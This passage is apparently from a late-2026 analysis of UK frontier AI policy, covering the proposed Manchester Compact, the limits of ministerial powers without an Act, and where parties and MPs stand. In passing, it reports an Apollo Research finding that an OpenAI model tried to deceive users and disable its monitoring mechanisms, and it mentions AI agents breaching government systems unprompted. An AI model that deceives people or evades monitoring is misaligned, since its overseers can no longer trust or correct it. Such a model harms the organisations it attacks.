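The prospects are better than a year earlier, mainly because the developers themselves are asking for limits. On 30 November Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* also reported that large Democratic gains in the American midterm elections had made Congress more likely to pass safety laws.

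President Trump is the main obstacle to an international agreement. He dismissed the need for guardrails in September, but said in early November that he did not mind them, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Burnham seems to have had this in mind when he told the Liaison Committee that he wanted "global guardrails" and credited the word to Trump.

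Trump might therefore sign a compact that calls for openness and cooperation, but he is unlikely to accept one that gives foreign inspectors rights inside American companies. The budget of the American testing body also suggests that testing is not a high priority for him. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

The G20 is also poorly suited to making binding rules. Its leaders normally agree declarations by consensus, and these are political promises that no court enforces. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same in Manchester, but an AI agreement would achieve little without the country that has most of the leading developers.

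Britain has some strengths as a host. AISI's knowledge is useful to every government that fears these models, and Burnham can talk to the heads of the companies. According to The Week, Robert Booth of The Guardian compared the role Burnham wants to Harold Macmillan's as go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, but the two superpowers had just come close to war and both wanted the ban.

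An agreement in Manchester on something like the four principles is quite likely, since they are general enough for most governments to accept. An agreement with inspections and penalties by the same date is unlikely, because such agreements usually take years to negotiate and the governments have not yet published a draft.

The summit's date is also a problem. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would grow more than fivefold before the leaders meet. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that automated research might speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. If they are right, safeguards would be most useful during the year of negotiation. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit, which is a good argument for passing the parts of a British law that do not depend on anyone else's agreement.

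### Which of the principles would bind anyone?

Byrne was right that Burnham's principles resemble his committee's report, but the committee wanted legal duties and a regulator to enforce them. The table compares the principles with the report and shows how far the government could go without an Act.

| Burnham's principle | What the Business Committee wanted | What ministers can do without new law | What would need an Act |
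|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Safeguards during training, testing and use; a regulator that can pause or stop them | Publish AISI standards; set conditions in government contracts | Any duty on developers to keep people in control, and any power to stop a model |
| Transparency | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses; safety evidence before release | Ask companies to report and publish what they share | A duty to report, with penalties |
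| Independent verification | A legal right of access and independent checks of developers' claims | Test models and place experts in companies, if the companies agree | Access without consent, and limits on what a company can redact |
| AI for good | Criminal offences for harmful use; stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights | Fund useful research; prosecute hackers under existing law | Limits on who can have a dangerous model or publish one |

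The clause ministers added to the cyber security bill in the autumn could provide part of the second row, but it probably would not give AISI a general right to examine new models.

The principles leave out several things the committee thought necessary. Burnham did not say who would decide how dangerous a model can be, who would order a company to stop, or who would pay the victims. His first principle is that "we" can intervene when AI goes wrong, but "we" could mean the developer's engineers or the government.

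The fourth principle may also divide ministers. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors". Narayan praised open-source software in July because it had let children without money learn to program, and he wanted some of the same openness in AI. Ministers could pursue both aims by limiting only the most dangerous models, but somebody would have to decide which models those are.

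The UK would still need its own law even if the summit succeeded. In Britain, a treaty does not create duties for companies until Parliament passes legislation to carry it out, and a G20 declaration would have even less legal force. If ministers wait until November 2027 to start drafting a bill, Parliament is unlikely to pass it before late 2028, and the regulator would then have to recruit staff.

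Ministers have a reasonable case for waiting to settle the details. If Britain chose its own thresholds now and the G20 agreed different ones, developers would face two sets of rules, and Britain would have to amend its new law almost immediately. Other governments might also see a country with strict rules as a less neutral host for the negotiations. But ministers could leave the thresholds to regulations and prepare the rest of the bill during the negotiations. Britain would also find it easier to persuade other countries to accept compulsory verification if it had already required it at home.

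## Where do the parties and individual MPs stand?

By early December 2026 the sharpest disagreement over frontier AI was inside the Labour Party. Labour ministers wanted an international agreement before a British law, while the committees chaired by Labour MPs Liam Byrne and Alex Sobel had called for legislation. The Liberal Democrats and Plaid Cymru also wanted binding rules. The Conservative front bench criticised Labour for indecision but had not promised a law of its own.

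MPs have had few chances to vote on frontier AI regulation, so most of the evidence of their positions comes from speeches, parliamentary questions and signatures. A front-bench spokesperson's demands are usually party policy, while a backbencher's are personal unless the party has adopted them.

### The debate of 10 December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a 90-minute debate in Westminster Hall a week after Kendall told MPs not to expect a general AI bill. Members agreed without a vote to the non-binding motion "That this House has considered AI safety".

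Mohamed thanked the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare. He began with AI's benefits in medicine and science, then turned to scams, job losses and a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations. He ended with the danger of human extinction, quoting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), he complained that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies". That is an exaggeration, but the comparison is fair for the safety of a new model, since food businesses have to meet safety rules before they sell anything.

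The other speakers had about three minutes each, apart from the front benches. The transcript on Westminster Brief shows how widely their concerns varied:

| Speaker | Party | Main demand or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed | Independent | An AI bill with cross-party support, and perhaps a select committee on AI |
| Sarah Russell | Labour | Rules made specifically for AI; action on bias against women and on apps that make fake nude images |
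| Ayoub Khan | Independent | Protection against AI disinformation |
| Luke Charters | Labour | Teaching children to use AI; chatbots that rely on NHS health advice |
| Jim Shannon | Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) | A balance between AI's benefits and dangers such as voice-cloning scams |
| Anneliese Dodds | Labour | An AI bill with compulsory evaluation of frontier models in advance |
| Shockat Adam | Independent | A comprehensive AI bill, independent oversight and a stronger statutory role for AISI |
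| Neil Duncan-Jordan | Labour | Strong regulation, broad international agreement and a levy on firms that replace large workforces with AI |
| Martin Wrigley | Liberal Democrat | Regulating how people use AI, not the technology itself |
| Mark Sewards | Labour | Proportionate rules that leave businesses room to experiment |
| Ben Lake | Plaid Cymru | A global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it |
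| Chris Evans | Labour | Protection for novelists whose work developers use for training |
| Emily Darlington | Labour | Regulation, technical standards and more transparency |
| Victoria Collins | Liberal Democrat front bench | An AI bill, a digital bill of rights and an AI safety agency |
| Ben Spencer | Conservative front bench | A clear government plan that does not copy the EU |

Most of them spoke about harms that were already happening. After Mohamed, only Lake spent his whole speech on the most advanced systems. He cited a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that an OpenAI model had tried to deceive users and disable the mechanisms that monitored it. He wanted Britain to bring the United States and China together as it had at Bletchley Park, and complained that later summits had put economic growth ahead of safety.

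Adam warned that companies would fight any British law. He said California had tried to regulate catastrophic risks from AI, but intense lobbying had defeated the bill even though four in five Americans supported it. However, a few months before the debate, California had passed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This suggests that lobbying can weaken regulation without preventing it.

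Dodds asked the most specific question about frontier models. She asked for a timetable for the AI bill and whether it would require advance evaluations and openness from companies about safety. She also said she did not fully agree with ministers that AI companies were keeping to their international agreements.

In his first Westminster Hall debate as a minister, Narayan gave no timetable and did not commit to a bill. He said the government did not speculate about legislation but would tell Parliament when it planned to consult. He defended regulating AI at the point of use, and said that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and helped companies improve their safeguards. In reply to Lake, he listed Britain's work with allies and its discussions at the G7, the OECD and the UN, but did not say whether the government supported a prohibition.

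Narayan, the minister, gave fuller answers on chatbots, which Kendall had promised to examine. He also said equality law prevented AI-driven discrimination. Russell, a specialist equality lawyer, interrupted to say she knew of no British court cases about the kind of bias she had described. Narayan offered to look at any gaps she could identify. Russell's point was a good one, because a legal right does little for people who cannot find out that an AI system has treated them unfairly.

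Mohamed raised the issue again at question time on 20 May 2026, asking whether voluntary commitments were enough when experts were comparing the danger with nuclear and biological threats. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records Narayan listing AISI, the industry that checks AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. According to Westminster Brief, he then pointed to a new power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act. That power would help with chatbots that produce illegal content but does not let anyone inspect a frontier model before release.

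### Ben Lake's debate of 19 November 2026

Lake's next debate was in the main Commons chamber, in time allotted by the Backbench Business Committee. It took place the day after Byrne's committee had published its proposals for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that he would ask the government to do three things:

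- restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence"
- introduce binding regulations for the most powerful systems
- use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation

His evidence was stronger than in December 2025, when he had relied on laboratory tests and the warnings of eminent scientists. He could now cite four developers that had disclosed misbehaviour by their own systems, and AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. He argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology, but accepted that AI could help the economy and scientific research.

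Lake called this the first debate in the chamber on regulating advanced AI. That is probably right if he meant a debate devoted to the subject, but MPs had discussed AI there before. Matt Warman, a Conservative, opened a general debate on AI in June 2023, also in backbench time, and was surprised that nobody had held one earlier (*PARLIAMENTARY DEBATE*). MPs had also discussed Sobel's shutdown power in the chamber while debating the cyber security bill.

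On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that the debate would take place that evening. Nation.Cymru later gave the date as 19 November in *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. On the morning of 19 November, Davies still described the debate as the first, so the October one almost certainly did not go ahead. Neither article explains the change. Backbench debates get only the time left after ministerial statements and urgent questions, so a busy Monday can easily leave no time for one.

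Press reports covered Lake's argument but not the minister's reply. The government answered eleven days later, when Burnham prioritised an international agreement over further British legislation. Lake welcomed the Prime Minister's commitment to seek common standards, saying there was "no time to lose".

### Labour

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. Labour ministers no longer promise this, at least until other countries agree on common principles, but several of the party's MPs still want it.

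#### Ministers

Ministers agree more about legislation than about how frightened people should be. Burnham spoke on 30 November of a dangerous "tipping point". That week Times Radio asked Narayan whether he agreed with an expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her awake. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he answered, according to Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

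Narayan added that in the long term Britain could reduce the risks only by building the technology at home, shaped by its own values. This fits the government's view that it has little power over foreign companies, since ministers could regulate a British developer much more easily. But another company developing superintelligence would not make the technology any safer unless Parliament required that company to behave differently from its rivals.

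Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, was much calmer. On 6 December he said that many of AI's dangers were "traditional challenges with modern technology", and compared them with the arrival of nuclear weapons and chemical and biological threats, according to LBC's *AI risks largely ‘traditional challenges with modern technology’, Streeting says*. He meant this as reassurance, but the comparison also helps those who want regulation, because Britain did not leave nuclear or chemical safety to voluntary agreements. Nuclear operators need a licence, and international inspectors check that countries are not making chemical weapons.

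Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued against a British law in his BBC interview the same day. According to Nation.Cymru, he suggested people who wanted one were looking for "emotionally satisfying" steps. That description does not fit Byrne's committee well, since the committee had taken evidence from four developers and listed the powers regulators lacked.

#### Committee chairs and backbenchers

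Byrne wants a statutory regulator that can stop a model, as his committee recommended in November. When he questioned Burnham on 30 November, he said that the urgent issue of the past month was companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" (Byrne published the exchange). AISI's letter was more cautious, so Byrne was describing something companies might do in future but were not yet doing.

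Sobel, a Labour backbencher, has gone furthest, calling for a general AI law, a new regulator, a power to shut down AI systems and a ban on superintelligence. In LabourList in December 2025, he blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill and reminded Labour members of their manifesto.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, has pressed ministers for answers but has been more cautious about proposing her own. In the December 2025 debate she said that Britain had held back from regulating the internet to help innovation, and had ended up with a few very large companies and less innovation and safety than people might want. Onwurah, who used to work for Ofcom, said that UK law already applied to AI and that the question was whether AI needed its own new rules.

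About one in sixteen Labour MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by spring 2026. It calls for much the same as the party promised in its manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign it without departing from party policy.

#### Darren Jones's proposal for a treaty

On 9 September 2026, Darren Jones, who was Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister under Starmer, called for an international treaty on superintelligence in response to warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. LBC reported that he wrote to Burnham, UN secretary-general António Guterres and OECD head Mathias Cormann. Writing to both the UN and the OECD made sense because China belongs to the UN but not the OECD.

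Jones's treaty would regulate the development of superintelligence, while Sobel's bill would prohibit it. The treaty would also go further than Burnham's Manchester Compact, which need not create any legal obligations.

Governments that hope to benefit from superintelligence might accept Jones's approach more readily than a ban, but it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors enforcing a ban would only need to find out whether someone was trying to build a superintelligence. Jones's treaty would also require them to judge whether the work was safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. In the quoted parts of his letter, Jones does not say who would make that judgement or what would happen to a developer whose work was found unsafe.

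In May, while still a minister, Jones had emphasised a different kind of law. He told the BBC's *Question Time* that Americans let harm happen and then sue, while the EU tries to predict harm and regulates badly. He said Britain was good at "legislating for outcomes", for example with a rule that a product must not hurt children (LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing*). Such laws work well when regulators can see a harm and correct it, but a loss of control over superintelligence might be impossible to correct, which is a good reason to treat it differently. Jones also complained in May that democracies make laws very slowly, and an international treaty would probably take even longer than an Act.

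### Conservatives

The Conservative front bench has criticised Labour's handling of AI without taking a clear position on regulating frontier developers. The party's spokesperson, Ben Spencer, told MPs that Labour had been "completely inconsistent" about legislation, and that the uncertainty damaged public trust and discouraged investment (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). Ministers could have met that complaint either by passing a law or by ruling one out.

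Spencer warned against following the EU's example. He thought it naive or even dangerous to expect hostile states to obey international agreements on AI, so he wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly, especially in defence. His point about hostile states is a strong argument against any treaty without inspections, but a much weaker one against British rules on testing, because requiring OpenAI to report an incident to AISI would not give a hostile state an advantage.

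Julia Lopez, the shadow technology secretary, also complained of "regulatory uncertainty" when she appeared with Jones in May 2026. She was more concerned about the costs of energy and of employing people, which she said kept technology companies from basing themselves in Britain.

The Conservatives' specific proposals have been modest. In February 2026 Spencer proposed that organisations report new kinds of AI failure to their regulators. The previous Conservative government chose not to create an AI regulator, and the front bench has not clearly departed from that policy.

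Conservative peers disagree with one another much more openly. On 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes asked the government to assess the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate Lord Harper, Transport Secretary under Sunak, opposed a single AI regulator. He said existing regulators should apply a set of principles to AI and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

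Lord Fairfax of Cameron is more worried about catastrophe. He opened a debate on 8 January 2026 by describing superintelligence as "the most pressing issue facing humanity", and cited a warning from the head of MI5 that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister under Sunak, has supported binding global rules, and Lord Goldsmith signed the September letter in favour of Sobel's ban. These views are less common among Conservative MPs, only three of whom had signed ControlAI's statement by the spring.

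### Liberal Democrats

The Liberal Democrats want a general AI law and a global pause on superintelligence. Their 2024 manifesto promised a well-resourced framework for regulating AI across every sector. In December 2025 Victoria Collins, the party's science and technology spokesperson, asked when the AI bill would come to Parliament. She also called for a digital bill of rights and an AI safety agency that could be based in Britain. She mentioned the agency while discussing international cooperation, so she probably did not mean a domestic regulator like the one Byrne's committee wants.

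Sir Ed Davey has since taken up superintelligence at Prime Minister's Questions. He raised the missing test of Mythos 5.1 on 9 September 2026, and on 2 December he asked Burnham to "lead the charge for a global pause on superintelligent AI". Burnham replied that ministers would begin the conversation on AI at the G20 meeting in Miami later that month, but did not commit to a pause. Davey's position differs from Sobel's because a pause would not be permanent, although Davey has not made clear what would have to happen before development could resume.

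In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments to give AISI enforcement powers and to create a power to shut down AI systems. No senior member of any other party represented in the Commons has tabled such detailed amendments on both.

Martin Wrigley was less enthusiastic about regulating the technology itself. In December 2025 he compared doing so to regulating the wheel instead of the car, and said that AI made existing harms quicker and easier to cause but did not create new ones. He also said that AI is difficult to test because it may answer the same question differently each time, whereas ordinary software should give the same result, which testers can check against the answer they expect. This is a reason to regulate uses carefully, but also to examine powerful models before release, because the businesses that use them may have no good way to test them.

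### Plaid Cymru, the SNP and the Greens

All four Plaid Cymru MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by spring 2026. Lake presents his campaign as the party's own, and said in November that Plaid was "at the forefront of this vital conversation". Plaid therefore has a clearer position on advanced AI than many larger parties. It wants binding rules in Britain, an international agreement, and restrictions on superintelligence.

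It is not entirely clear how strict those restrictions would be. In December 2025 Lake wanted a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under some democratic control. By late 2026 he was asking for restrictions on its development and for common safeguards. He may simply have adapted his wording to what Burnham might accept.

The Greens' 2024 manifesto called for a precautionary approach to regulating AI and for Britain to align with Europe. All four Green MPs elected that year signed the statement. This amounts to support for binding rules, but not necessarily for any particular regulator or for Sobel's bill.

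Five of the nine SNP MPs elected in 2024 signed the statement, and SNP parliamentarians were among the signatories of the September letter supporting the ban. These signatures show what those members think but do not establish party policy. No SNP or Green MP spoke in the December 2025 debate.

### Reform UK

Reform UK takes no position on any of the four questions in the debates, bills and letters described so far. None of its MPs spoke in the December 2025 debate, and none of the five elected in 2024 had signed ControlAI's statement by spring 2026. Most MPs in every large party had not signed it either, so this does not mean they opposed it.

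Reform promised in July 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it regards as a threat to free speech. This suggests the party would be wary of giving Ofcom more power over what chatbots can say. The promise is weak evidence about whether Reform would want AISI to test a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, because such testing has little to do with free speech.

In October 2026 Narayan criticised people on "the further right" who would let technology tycoons do as they liked with the economy. According to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, he also criticised people further to the left who did not want to build AI at all. He named no party, so his remark is not evidence of Reform's policy.

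### Northern Irish parties and independents

Jim Shannon of the DUP told MPs in December 2025 that his constituents were already receiving convincing scams. He had read that robots and AI might take over most jobs within 20 years, and he worried that children would stop thinking for themselves. He asked for a balance between AI's benefits and dangers but took no position on frontier developers. Baroness Foster, a former DUP leader who no longer sits for the party, backed the superintelligence ban in September 2026.

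The Alliance Party's only MP and one of the two from the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) had signed ControlAI's statement. Sinn Féin won seven seats in 2024, but its MPs do not take them, so they do not speak in Commons debates.

Independent MPs, who have no party line and speak only for themselves, have been unusually active. Mohamed, Khan, Adam and Adnan Hussain all contributed to the December 2025 debate. Hussain argued that innovation and safety were not opposites and that clear rules could increase public trust. Adam wanted the government to restore safety, including bias and human rights, to AISI's work and to give the institute a stronger statutory remit.

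### Positions on four questions

The first table covers the parties. A dash means the party's representatives did not address the question in the speeches and statements described above, not that the party is opposed.

| Party | Binding rules for frontier developers | New regulator | Power to stop a model | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour government | International principles first (30 November 2026) | No commitment (20 November 2026) | Rejected a "kill switch" (September 2026), but wants to be able to make essential services stop using a risky product (August 2026) | Did not support Sobel's bill (8 September 2026) |
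| Conservative front bench | Wanted a clear plan, without endorsing binding rules (10 December 2025) | Decided against one in government (March 2023) | – | Doubted that hostile states would obey international limits (10 December 2025) |
| Liberal Democrats | Called for an AI bill (10 December 2025) | AI safety agency, probably international (10 December 2025) | Proposed by Lord Clement-Jones (autumn 2026) | Global pause (2 December 2026) |
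| Plaid Cymru | Yes (19 November 2026) | – | – | Global prohibition until people can control it (10 December 2025) |
| Greens | Yes; all four MPs elected in 2024 signed a statement asking for them (by spring 2026) | – | – | – |
| SNP | Five of nine MPs signed the same statement (by spring 2026) | – | – | Some members signed the letter backing a ban (11 September 2026) |
| Alliance and SDLP | One MP from each signed the statement (by spring 2026) | – | – | – |
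| DUP | – | – | – | – |
| Reform UK | – | – | – | – |

Individual members have often been more specific than their parties:

| Member | Binding rules for frontier developers | New regulator | Power to stop a model | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel (Labour) | Yes (8 September 2026) | Yes, in his committee's report (14 September 2026) | Yes (June 2026) | Yes (8 September 2026) |
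| Liam Byrne (Labour) | Yes, in his committee's report (18 November 2026) | Yes (same report) | Yes (same report) | – |
| Darren Jones (Labour) | Through a treaty (9 September 2026) | – | – | No; wanted regulated development (9 September 2026) |
| Anneliese Dodds (Labour) | Yes, with compulsory evaluation (10 December 2025) | – | – | – |
| Dame Chi Onwurah (Labour) | Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough (4 September 2026) | – | – | – |
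| Iqbal Mohamed (independent) | Yes (20 May 2026) | – | – | – |
| Shockat Adam (independent) | Yes (10 December 2025) | Independent oversight and a stronger AISI (10 December 2025) | – | – |
| Lord Holmes (Conservative) | General AI bill (4 June 2026) | AI Authority, in his own bill (March 2025) | – | – |
| Lord Harper (Conservative) | Preferred principles applied by existing regulators (4 June 2026) | No (4 June 2026) | – | – |

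Binding rules have the broadest support among members, but far fewer have said who should enforce them or whether anyone should be able to stop a model.

### What divides members?

#### Which harms should come first?

Some MPs are most concerned about harms AI already causes, such as chatbots answering children's questions about suicide and fake nude images of women. Others worry most that AI could kill everyone. Evie Breese described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that had already happened. She mentioned a false AI intelligence report that could have led to war, which shows how serious existing harms can be.

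Those who would start with present harms argue that the victims already exist and Parliament can see whether a law has helped them. Those who would put catastrophe first reply that nobody could repair one afterwards. MPs can address both, and Mohamed, Adam and Sobel want to. But parliamentary time is limited, and Labour's planned bill became harder to pass after ministers widened it to include copyright, so two separate bills might be safer than one large one.

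The summer's incidents blurred the distinction. An AI agent that breaks into a government website causes immediate harm and also shows that its developer failed to contain it. Wrigley's view in December 2025 that AI mostly made familiar harms easier was reasonable then, but it is harder to defend now that agents have attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

#### Does safety cost growth?

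Mark Sewards had a practical reason to think that safety controls make AI less useful. In August 2025 a business in his Leeds constituency built an AI version of him that could talk to constituents at any hour. With loose controls it was interesting but wrote dating profiles and could say things that were untrue, while with strict controls it mostly repeated prepared answers. Sewards read thousands of transcripts himself, found that the system created work instead of saving it, and shut it down.

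His experience illustrates the problem for chatbots, which are usually less useful when they refuse more often. It is less relevant to a law on frontier developers, because AISI can test whether a model can design a weapon, and a company can report that an agent has escaped, without making the product worse for ordinary customers.

Collins and Emily Darlington argued that safety would help growth because businesses will not buy AI they do not trust. Dodds cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. People do not always act on what they tell researchers, and many already use chatbots that nobody has approved. The finding is still a reason to doubt Lopez's suggestion that regulation mainly puts companies off, especially if the rules are clear.

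Narayan said the real division was between people who were passive about AI and those who actively shaped it, rather than between people for and against it. This describes his own spending well, but it doesn't address whether the government should shape AI by law. The October Budget included a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government. The laboratory could be very useful in a pandemic, but ministers who depend on companies for such projects may be reluctant to impose rules those companies dislike.

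#### Should Britain act alone?

Nearly every member who has spoken on the subject wants some international cooperation, but they disagree about whether Britain should legislate before there is an international agreement. Reynolds thinks legislating first would risk Britain's access to foreign models. Lake and Byrne's committee want British rules and an international agreement at the same time.

Members also differ over which countries to work with. Dodds wanted Britain to act with the EU because "we have strength in numbers", and Collins agreed with a colleague who suggested looking at alignment with EU rules. Spencer warned against the EU's approach and preferred to cooperate with allies on defence. Lake and Davey want an agreement that includes the United States and China, since a limit on superintelligence that excluded either country would achieve little.

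#### How much should Parliament leave to ministers?

Jones wanted to make law faster by giving ministers powers before they had decided exactly how to use them. The Crime and Policing Act did this by letting ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with chatbots. Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative spokesman in the Lords, called this power "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". Henry VIII powers let ministers change an Act without a new bill.

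Any frontier AI law would raise the same problem, because its thresholds would need frequent changes. Members who fear AI but distrust ministers could therefore support the law's aim and still vote against it.

#### Where does the division run within parties?

Holding ministerial office seems to affect members' positions more than party does. In 2023 Labour's Peter Kyle mocked Sunak for refusing to hurry, but Kyle's own bill never appeared while he was in office. Camrose was a minister in the government that rejected legislation, and later called for binding global rules. Jones made his appeal for a treaty after leaving the government. Ministers may know more about the risks of legislating, such as trouble with Washington, but they also take the blame if a law goes wrong. One exception is Harper, who has kept to the approach he supported in Cabinet.

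For now, ministers have the votes they need in the Commons. On the 2024 election results, about 90 Labour MPs would have to vote with every other party to defeat the government, and the Conservatives might not join them. The 25 who signed ControlAI's statement would be far too few. But ministers sometimes make concessions before a vote. In June 2025 the government gave way on much of its plan to cut disability benefits after more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment against it.
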